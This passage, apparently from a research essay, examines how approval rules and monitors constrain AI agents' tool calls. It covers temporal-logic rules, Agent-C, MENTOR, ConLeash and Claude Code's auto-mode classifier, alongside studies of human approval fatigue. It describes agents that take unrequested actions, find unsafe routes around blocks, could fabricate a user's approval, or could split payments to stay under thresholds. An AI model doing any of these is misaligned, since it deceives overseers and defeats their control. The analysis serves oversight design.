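The formula only restricts payments, so an agent that never pays anyone satisfies it. Logicians call the formula vacuously true in this case. An agent that gets an approval and then fails to pay also satisfies it.

For this reason, the share of sessions in which an agent keeps a rule is not a good measure by itself. Dantas and colleagues use the Safe Success Rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while keeping the rule. The idle agent keeps the rule in 100% of tasks but has a Safe Success Rate of zero. The two measures can also differ widely for agents that attempt the tasks. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, on τ-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, the software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.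 Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

A user would also expect an agent, at a minimum, to respect a refusal and to do approved work, and each of these expectations needs its own rule.

**A refusal is respected.** The main rule already blocks a rejected request, because nobody approved it, but it leaves two gaps. The first arises when the agent has proposed the same payment twice. The officer approves R-4, then sees R-5, notices that the invoice is wrong, and rejects it. R-4 is still valid, so the agent can pay. If reject(a) is true of a decision that rejects any request for call a, the repair is

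G(exec(a, r) → (¬reject(a) S confirm(a, r)))

After a rejection, the monitor would then delete every open entry with the same call. This occasionally cancels too much, for example when the officer wants to pay one of two equal instalments but not the other, and one more request is then needed.

The second gap is that the agent can keep asking. Let request(a) be true when the agent proposes call a, and reopen(a) when a person raises the matter again. The rule is

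G(request(a) → ¬(¬reopen(a) S reject(a)))

The agent may not propose a call that someone has rejected unless a person has since reopened the matter. If the rule compares whole calls, the agent can accidentally get around it by requesting €419 instead of €420, so the rule should probably compare only the payee and the invoice.

**Approved work gets done.** This rule needs an operator that refers to the future. F φ ("eventually") is true at an event if φ is true at that event or at a later one. Then

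G(confirm(a, r) → F(exec(a, r) ∨ cancelled(a, r)))

requires every approval to end in a payment or a cancellation. A monitor cannot enforce this by refusing payments, because the violation is a payment that never comes, and until the session ends it might still come. A deadline makes the violation visible at a definite time. With F≤600s in place of F, the approval of R-3 breaks the rule at 920 s, when the agent has neither paid Birch nor lost the approval. The software could remind the agent a few minutes earlier and alert the officer at the deadline. It could also run the stored call as soon as the officer approves, which would have paid Birch at 320 s. But then the agent could not hold back a payment because of something it learned while waiting.

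### Agent-C

Two research systems already enforce rules about the order of an agent's calls. One is Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where developers write rules with predicates such as Before and After. One rule for an online shop lets the agent look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. The Before predicate requires every call of one kind to follow an earlier call of another kind that meets a stated condition. This is the same pattern as G(exec(a) → O confirm(a)).

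When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. Z3, a program that determines whether any values can make a set of formulas true, then checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can restart from the beginning of the call, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, it records an error message for the model to read.

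Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each table cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and domain | Runs that kept the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
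| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, so they mainly show that the program works. The last column is more informative, because a strict monitor could easily have reduced it. Agent-C doubled the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within the rules, and raised that share by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for the two commercial models. In 17 other retail tasks, a simulated customer wanted something that the rules forbid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules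 without a monitor.

Agent-C's handling of confirmation is much weaker than its handling of the order of tool calls. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, which records the user's approval in the trace. The rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier action_confirmed with the same tool name and order number. This ties the approval to selected arguments, which may be enough for cancelling an order. But the model itself calls action_confirmed, so the trace shows only that the model reported the user's approval. Enforcement makes this worse, because if the model tries to cancel an order without that earlier call, Agent-C has it generate calls until one complies, and calling action_confirmed always complies. A run in which the model invented the user's approval would still count as compliant.

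### MENTOR

MENTOR (Anand and colleagues), whose travel rules track each pair of cities separately, also enforces duties. The distance-check rules alone would let an agent check the distance and stop, so MENTOR adds a rule that the requested booking must eventually succeed. Until then, the booking is an "open duty", and MENTOR blocks the agent from ending the task while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

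In MENTOR, a language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments) translates a company manual into temporal formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. The software then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. At each point in the game, it blocks tools that would make a violation unavoidable and marks those that bring the agent closer to finishing. When MENTOR refuses a call, it names another that the agent may make instead.

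This advice seems very important. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard, a competing system that uses a language model to judge each call, blocked 50 calls in a row. The agent, a small open-weight model called Gemma 4, was trying to book a flight. DynaGuard blocked even plain lookups because it wrongly judged that the user had to confirm them first, and the agent kept cycling through the same three calls. The run satisfied every rule of the form G(exec → …).

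Anand and colleagues report the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded. On their own benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini's share rose in all four domains, from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40%, and 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 points. With only 43 to 57 tasks per domain and standard errors of 5 to 8 points, the smaller gains could be noise. On another group's bank-service test, the small model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%.

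### What each system would need

Both systems could express most of the confirmation rule, with some help from the surrounding software.

| Condition | Agent-C | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| A person's decision | Confirmation events from software outside the agent's tools | The same |
| Binding | Already possible, if the rule compares every argument or a digest | Already possible, if each statement carries the digest |
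| Single use | A ban on two payments that cite the same request | A count of earlier payments under the request, which must be zero |
| Freshness | A function, supplied by the tool's developer, that returns the age of the approval | A timestamp that the software adds to every event |
| Invalidation | A comparison of the record's version at approval with its current version | Outside changes entered into the trace as events |
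| Approved work gets done | An After rule; a session that ends too early gets an error mark | An open duty |

The main obstacle to using MENTOR is that it controls only tool calls, so Anand and colleagues say it does not suit settings that require interaction with humans. A developer could present the approval request as a tool that returns the officer's decision. The officer should decide by pressing a button, because MENTOR relies on a second model to turn free text, such as a typed "ok", into labels, and the quality of those labels varies widely. In one domain, agents built on the small model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 5% when Qwen3 supplied them. The duty to pay would also have to count the officer's refusal as an acceptable outcome, because otherwise the agent could never finish after a "no".

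MENTOR's advice would also need care. When an argument breaks a constraint, MENTOR looks for a value that satisfies it, which works well if the agent may book economy class but not business class. But if the agent tries to pay €2,000 after somebody has approved €200, MENTOR might suggest paying €200 when it should suggest asking the officer.

MENTOR's logic has no operator S, but it can express invalidation with W ("weak until"). The statement φ W ψ means that φ stays true until ψ first becomes true, or for the rest of the trace if ψ never does. The rule becomes

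(¬exec(a, r) W confirm(a, r)) ∧ G(changed(a) → (¬exec(a, r) W confirm(a, r)))

In words, the agent may not pay before the first approval, and after every change it may not pay before a new one.

Each predicate in Agent-C concerns one call or relates two, so no single predicate can require that nothing happened between the approval and the payment. Comparing versions comes close, and Agent-C already makes similar comparisons when it checks who owns an order. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent runs, and the change to Birch's account at 200 s breaks that assumption. A comparison at 210 s would still catch that change, but it would miss an edit made after Agent-C reads the version and before the payment.

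## Whether people who approve have reviewed

In the session with Acme and Birch, the monitor would have given the same five answers if the officer had approved every request without reading it. This leads to an argument that a company can satisfy a confirmation rule and gain little from it:

1. The trace records that a person decided, but not whether they reviewed the request.
2. People who receive many requests review them less carefully.
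3. People who review less carefully approve more harmful requests.
4. So a company that knows its agent kept the rule still knows little about whether the agent's actions were safe.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and the conclusion is broader than the steps support.

### What the trace can show about review

The trace alone can't show whether an officer read a card before approving it, because an officer who reads the card for ten seconds leaves the same trace as one who spends those ten seconds looking at a phone.

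Recording more events helps a little. An approval half a second after the card appears is good evidence that nobody read it, so a company could require at least three seconds between the display and the decision. But the officer with the phone would pass this check too, so timing can expose some rubber-stamping without establishing that a review took place.

A more direct way to find out is to show people requests that the researchers know to be harmful and count the refusals.

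### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode.

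The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
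| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone, but only 0.6 more than the classifier alone. Even the 0.6-point gain assumes that people would read as carefully if they knew a classifier was also checking.

The testers also refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes, but the testers and the classifier seem to have found the same commands difficult. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so one or two hard ones could explain this pattern.

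The 13.6% probably understates how often a finance officer would catch a bad payment. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they lost nothing by approving a destructive command. An officer whose name goes on the payment has more reason to read the request. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would be harder to catch.

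Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers or the classifier refused in this study. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, but those were a different set of calls.

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. These choices could have substantially affected the testers' result, but they would have to account for a more than sixfold difference for people to have done as well as the classifier.

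### Other tests of the classifier

The quality of the classifier matters more now that it answers most requests. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan from release 2.1.283. Anthropic's own earlier results were already worse than 89% for one kind of action. The classifier let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted.

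The least favourable result comes from a study outside the company. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to touch. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 server and software administration scenarios. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

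| Test | Who ran it | What it covered | Share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester study | Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Overeager agents | Anthropic | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Data theft | Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts | 5.7% |
| Red-teaming | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Artificial attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | Risky actions in 128 scenarios | 81% |

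The figures differ mainly because the tests contain different problems. A command that sends passwords to a stranger is dangerous whatever the user said. When a user asks for a clean-up without saying what to clean up, the classifier has to infer what the user meant, and it is much worse at this. Ji and colleagues also ran their test in April, before Anthropic announced improvements in August, so the current version may do better.

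Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often harm still occurred under auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. In another 102 tasks, where the harm was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval.

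These reductions are small, but the comparison is rough. The runs without approval used different agent software, each system attempted each task once, and Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival system. A Claude model might also do better as the classifier. In the tasks with hidden harm, though, a better classifier would not help much, because the command looks exactly like a harmless one, both to a classifier and to a person reading it.

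Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 scenarios in which planted text was meant to redirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the result. The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models without it.

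The classifier therefore seems better than an inattentive person at spotting obviously dangerous commands. It is much less clear whether it is better than an attentive person. Anthropic itself wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. It interprets this as a sign that many people approve without reviewing, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

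When harmful requests are rare, an officer's approval rate depends almost entirely on how they treat harmless requests, so it cannot show whether they notice the harmful ones. Suppose an officer gets 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 999, or 99.9%. An officer who refuses the harmful request and, out of caution, 29 harmless ones would approve 97%. So would an officer who approves the harmful request and refuses 30 harmless ones.

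The rise from 93% to 97% is no easier to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started to propose fewer things worth refusing. The rules that users write to skip prompts favour Anthropic's reading. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Because these rules cover familiar commands, the remaining requests should be riskier and the approval rate lower.

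Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions, so they do not approve everything they are shown. Claude presents each plan once, before the work starts and in ordinary language, and users evidently have opinions about it.

Users may reject plans more often than commands because plans more often need changes, even if they review both carefully. A plan has many parts, and a user may reject it because one step is in the wrong order. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changes, careful reviewers would reject them at those rates. Testing whether users review plans more carefully than commands would require a study that inserts a bad step into some plans, as the tester study did with commands.

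### Whether frequent requests reduce review

Researchers documented this problem long before language-model agents. Salerno and colleagues summarize studies of Android phones, which found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. They also cite research on security warnings, which found that repeated exposure reduces attention, an effect psychologists call habituation. Related research examines automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. These studies make approval fatigue plausible, but they examined standard warnings and older machines, not commands that an agent chooses during a task.

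Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over a session. People who approve without reading also get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more would include more careless testers. The drop is probably due partly to habituation and partly to this difference between testers.

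Fatigue within the session also explains little of the overall failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have rejected about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Many may have arrived with habits from years of similar prompts, so longer-term fatigue could still be the cause. But halving the number of requests per session is unlikely on its own to make reviewers attentive.

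The 2026 study of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people limit how much attention they give permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about them, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of it.

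In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If this selective approach worked, the testers should have caught far more than 13.6%, because people say they look out for clearly dangerous commands. People probably overstate how carefully they check. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

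The best evidence that people do review what they approve comes from people outside the software industry. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused these about 60% of the time and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. People who clicked without reading would not have told the two kinds apart so well.

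Yan also found no sign that people review better when they get fewer requests. In another group, a model approved eight of the routine actions, so the 44 participants saw ten requests, including all seven that went too far. They refused those seven 54% of the time. But even the full 18 requests in about 11 minutes are too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence against an effect of fatigue.

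Catch rates in the three experiments differ widely:

| Study | Who judged | Requests per person | Requests they should have refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Varied, over 50 for some | One | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 18 | 7 | 60% |

One likely reason is that bad requests were much rarer in Anthropic's study, so its testers had less reason to keep looking. But Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers read shell commands, and no experiment has varied only the share of harmful requests. An officer who gets 60 payment requests a day, nearly all of them fine, is closer to Anthropic's testers in how rarely bad requests appear, but closer to Yan's participants in how easy the requests are to read.

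The clearest effect of frequent requests may be that people turn them off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Whether harmful requests get through

The tester study shows that people approve dangerous commands when nothing is at stake. Evidence from real work points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may reflect riskier work as well as poorer review, but approval prompts did not prevent the harm in those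 6.3% of sessions.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. The two groups overlap.

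The 80 reports show people abandoning the rule that they approve each action, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Nobody approved the individual actions, so a monitor that required approval of each exact call would have refused them. The reports therefore do not show people approving actions without reviewing them.

Only the 31 reports with uninformative prompts resemble the case in the argument, where a person approves and harm follows. Even there, inattention may not be the cause, because someone who carefully reads a prompt such as "python3 setup.py" still can't tell from it what the script will do. Asking less often might reduce inattention, but only a better display or a check on the effect can help when prompts are uninformative.

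The counts from this collection cannot show how often review works, because people post about an agent that wiped a drive but rarely about a request they refused.

Suppose the officer answers 15,000 requests a year and one in 1,000 is harmful. The officer would stop about two of the 15 harmful requests at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, and nine at the 60% rate in Yan's study. At the testers' rate, the argument's conclusion is nearly right, since the company can follow the rule perfectly while about 13 harmful payments go out with valid approvals.

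A confirmation rule is still useful when people approve actions without reviewing them, because it stops actions that nobody approved. It protects against repeated payments, changed accounts and agents that act unasked just as well when the officer clicks without reading. Compliance with the rule is therefore good evidence that the agent took no unapproved actions, but little evidence that the approved ones were wise.

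### What an unread approval is still good for

Some defenders of approval would reply that its purpose is not only to catch errors but also to assign responsibility, express consent and create a record.

With a named approver, the company knows who is responsible for a payment. Naming one may also improve review, since people read more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers had no such responsibility, so their catch rate does not establish how well a named approver would review.

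But holding someone responsible for an approval is only fair if they had time to review the request. With the ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewing 600 requests would take about five and a half hours. A company that sends an officer 600 requests a day on top of other work knows the officer won't read them. The approval then mostly shifts the blame from the people who designed the process to the officer.

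People may take risks with their own files and money, and an approval is their decision even if others think it careless. Yan distinguishes between actions the task authorized and actions the person wanted. Of the participants who approved each action individually, 88% agreed to an unrequested phone call to the airport. Some of them were probably glad of the call, so not every such approval should count as a failure to review.

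An unread approval is poor evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. They warn that software which learns from past approvals could incorrectly infer a preference from habit.

Approval leaves a record, which helps when damage comes to light late. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 10% noticed only later and 8% never did. Of the practitioners surveyed, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs. But a log of dispatched calls would provide most of this without asking anyone for approval. Approval adds a name, a time and a copy of what was on the screen, but it does not restore lost files. Where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether users recovered their data, 40% had permanently lost some or all of it.

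These replies are good reasons to keep asking for approval, but they do not justify counting approvals as evidence of safety.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law recognizes that a person who oversees a machine may simply agree with it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

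The awareness requirement in Article 14 is modest. The article sets no minimum catch rate or maximum number of requests per person, and it does not require evidence that anyone read a request. A company could train its officers about automation bias and log every approval, and the officers could still miss most harmful requests. A regulator has some room to object under the word "effectively", but how much is unclear until there are standards and cases.

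The Act also covers only high-risk systems, which are mostly safety components of regulated products and certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but one that pays supplier invoices probably would not. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a change in the law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

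The Act has its own confirmation rule for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature. The organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act requires verification as well as a decision, but the log would still contain only two confirmations. If each person caught 13.6% of the errors independently, the two together would catch about 25%. They would catch fewer if both tended to miss the same errors, as the testers and the classifier did.

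## Rules that ask less often or ask better

If officers miss most harmful requests, a company can send them fewer requests or change how they answer. Let ok(a, r) stand for everything the formal rule requires of a payment, from a faithful card to a fresh and unused approval. The rule is then G(exec(a, r) → ok(a, r)), and each remedy either exempts some calls from it or adds a condition.

### A cap on requests per hour

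The simplest remedy limits how many cards an officer sees. If n is the number of cards displayed in the past hour, including the current one, the added condition is

G(shown(r, R(a)) → n ≤ 10)

The monitor holds further requests in a queue, which causes delays, and an urgent payment may wait behind routine ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, recommends that an overloaded system slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

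The tester study gives a rough upper limit on how much a cap can help. Even if a cap kept officers at the testers' early-session catch rate of 17%, they would still approve 83 of 100 dangerous requests, compared with 86 at the testers' overall rate and 95 at the 5% rate seen after 50 or more prompts.

The case for caps otherwise rests on models and arguments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. Its results come from modelling, not from human reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also favours concentrating review on fewer cases, but calls the benefit to attention "a design claim rather than a demonstrated result".

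An officer can comply with a cap by approving ten requests an hour without reading any of them, so it is more useful to ask which requests to drop.

### Asking only about large or irreversible actions

A threshold rule applies the conditions to risky calls only:

G((exec(a, r) ∧ risky(a)) → ok(a, r))

Here risky(a) might be true of any payment above €500 and any irreversible action. An exempt payment loses every protection in ok(a, r), including single use, so if a €420 payment times out, the agent can send it again without asking.

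Small payments also add up. A single payment of €42,000 needs approval, but 100 payments of €420 do not. The repair is to count. Let spent be the total of unapproved payments in the past 24 hours, and define

risky(a) = amount(a) > €500 or spent + amount(a) > €2,000

The agent can now make four payments of €420 a day without asking, and the fifth goes to the officer. Over 250 working days, those payments could add up to €420,000, so the company should base the daily limit on how much it could lose in a year. The daily total has to cover all agents, sessions and suppliers together, because a separate total for each one would start again from zero.

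European payment law works in a similar way. Article 16 of the regulation on customer authentication exempts online payments of up to €30 from authentication, provided the bank also caps either their total at €100 or their number at five since the customer last authenticated. The cap resets at each authentication, which suits a customer who checks each payment. With an inattentive officer, a reset is weaker than a rolling window because any careless approval renews the allowance.

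*PlanTwin* (2026), a system in which a cloud model plans work on local data, makes the same calculation for each object a step touches. It adds the step's estimated cost to the object's running total and rejects the step if the sum exceeds a limit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes a side effect of such limits, in which an unwanted call can use up the budget and the monitor then refuses the call the user wanted. If the monitor asks for confirmation instead of refusing, the user only has to answer an extra prompt.

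People do object to small purchases when asked. In Yan's simulated day, the agent tried to add $12 of travel insurance and buy a $25 lounge pass, neither of which the user had requested. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 22 refused the insurance and 23 refused the pass. With a $50 threshold for confirmation, the agent would have bought both for everyone, spending an average of about $25 more per person. That seems a fair price for skipping two prompts, but not if it recurs every day.

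Deciding which tools are irreversible is another source of error. Yan had a language model label tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated a user who forbade each kind of action in turn. The labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%. Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that can be undone, during which the user can cancel. As a condition, this is

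(¬reject(r) S shown(r, R(a))) ∧ ¬O≤30s shown(r, R(a))

A timeout rule lets the agent act once the software has shown the confirmation card, 30 seconds have passed, and nobody has rejected it. These conditions can be met when nobody is at the screen, so the rule suits only actions that a later "undo" fully reverses.

Harm can also accumulate without any money moving, as when an agent builds a file from restricted data through several steps that are each permitted. The rule then has to track the sources of each file, so that a new file inherits the restrictions on everything the agent read to make it. Hossain and colleagues used such a tracker to block calls that broke the user's restriction or that the tracker could not evaluate. For one agent, this reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

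### Approving a plan

An officer who approves a plan answers once for several calls. Let plan(P) be the event in which a person approves plan P, and let next(P, a) be true if call a matches a step of P that is due and unused. The rule becomes

G(exec(a) → ∃P (next(P, a) ∧ O plan(P)))

The monitor then has to follow the agent's position in the plan. *Soteria* (2026), a system that plans an agent's work and checks it as it runs, has a monitor of roughly this kind. Before each call, the monitor adds the call to the trace and blocks it if the extended trace would violate any specification. After the call, it compares the tool's result with what the tool's description guarantees, and stops the run if they differ. The plan only guides the model, as a list of remaining steps, while the monitor enforces separate specifications. To enforce a plan that an officer approved, the company has to make the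 plan one of those specifications.

Plans usually leave out details that the agent will learn later. In the study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could add, delete, edit and split steps before the work began, but the model supplied the parameters of each action during execution. *ToolFence* (2026) shows how to bind such a parameter in advance. The authorization names the tool that must supply the value, and the monitor accepts only a value that this tool has returned in the current session. For the Halden invoice, the officer could approve this plan:

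1. Read invoice 1041.
2. Look up Halden Paper in the supplier file.
3. Pay the invoice total, at most €500, to the account from step 2.

If the agent takes an account number from an email, the monitor blocks the payment, because the email is not the declared source. It also blocks the payment if the lookup has not run. The check should specify the exact field, since an invoice often contains a subtotal or an old balance as well as the total.

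The officer no longer sees the actual amount and account. A false invoice for €480 would pass every check in this plan, but an officer reading a card for the payment might notice that the paper never arrived.

Users reject plans far more often than single actions, which is encouraging but does not show that they check each step. A user can approve a whole plan with one click without reading it. In Claude Code, that click also sets the session's permission mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Depending on the option chosen, the session may continue with manual review of each edit or in auto mode. The decision record should therefore include the mode as well as the plan.

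### Grants that a person can read

A grant saves requests only if the person can tell what it covers. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, which replaces "always allow this tool" with a choice of bounded scopes. It sits between an agent and its Model Context Protocol tools and reduces each call to four properties:

| Property | From narrow to broad |
|---|---|
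| Where data comes from | This file, its folder, the whole disk; or the internal network, then the public internet |
| Where data goes | The same scale |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary data only, then sensitive data as well |
| Effects | A set such as {read}, then larger sets such as {read, write} |

Write φ(a) for the four properties of call a, and φ(a) ⊑ g if the call is no broader than grant g on any of them. Ignoring one-off approvals, the rule is

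G(exec(a) → ∃g (φ(a) ⊑ g ∧ O grant(g)) ∧ ¬forbidden(a))

Suppose the officer lets the agent read files in the folder of October invoices. The agent can open another invoice there without asking. It has to ask before it opens the payroll folder, which is a broader location, or deletes an invoice, which is a new effect. If several rules cover a call, ConLeash follows the most specific one, and it asks if the most specific rules conflict. The last condition covers prohibitions that users write in English and that no grant can override. The ordering questionably treats the public internet as broader than the internal network, so a grant for the internet also covers the internal network. Many companies would want to allow one without the other.

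On 984 mostly synthetic sessions, ConLeash flagged every call that went beyond an earlier grant. In 50 real sessions from six developers, it detected 278 of 291 such calls, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6 and an ordinary "always allow" stopped none. This comparison favours ConLeash, because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own ordering to decide which calls went beyond a grant. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.

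They also ran a study in which 16 people used both ConLeash and a conventional prompt. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Earlier grants covered 41.9% of the calls, which ran without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. The main results measure how often people chose a scope, but a company also needs to know whether that scope was narrow enough. Before the study, only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. People with that habit may pick the broadest option on the list.

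The guarantee also depends on a language model, which translates each call into the four properties. If the model mistranslates a call, the exact comparison that follows uses the wrong facts. ConLeash cannot express a grant that ends at a certain time, such as "allow for today", so the freshness window has to come from elsewhere. None of the four properties measures an amount of money.

Yan tested a simpler kind of advance rule, and it reduced protection. A group of 35 participants set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until a prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they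 were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants approved 133 when prompted. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group only, so the comparison was not fully random.

### A classifier that decides first

A classifier can clear the routine calls and refer the rest to a person:

G(exec(a, r) → (approve_auto(r) ∨ ok(a, r)))

The company gives up human review of everything the classifier clears. Wang, Li and Tian found no product that screened requests by risk in this way as of April 2026. Claude Code's auto mode comes close, but its classifier normally blocks a risky call and lets the agent try another approach or ask the user for approval. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks.

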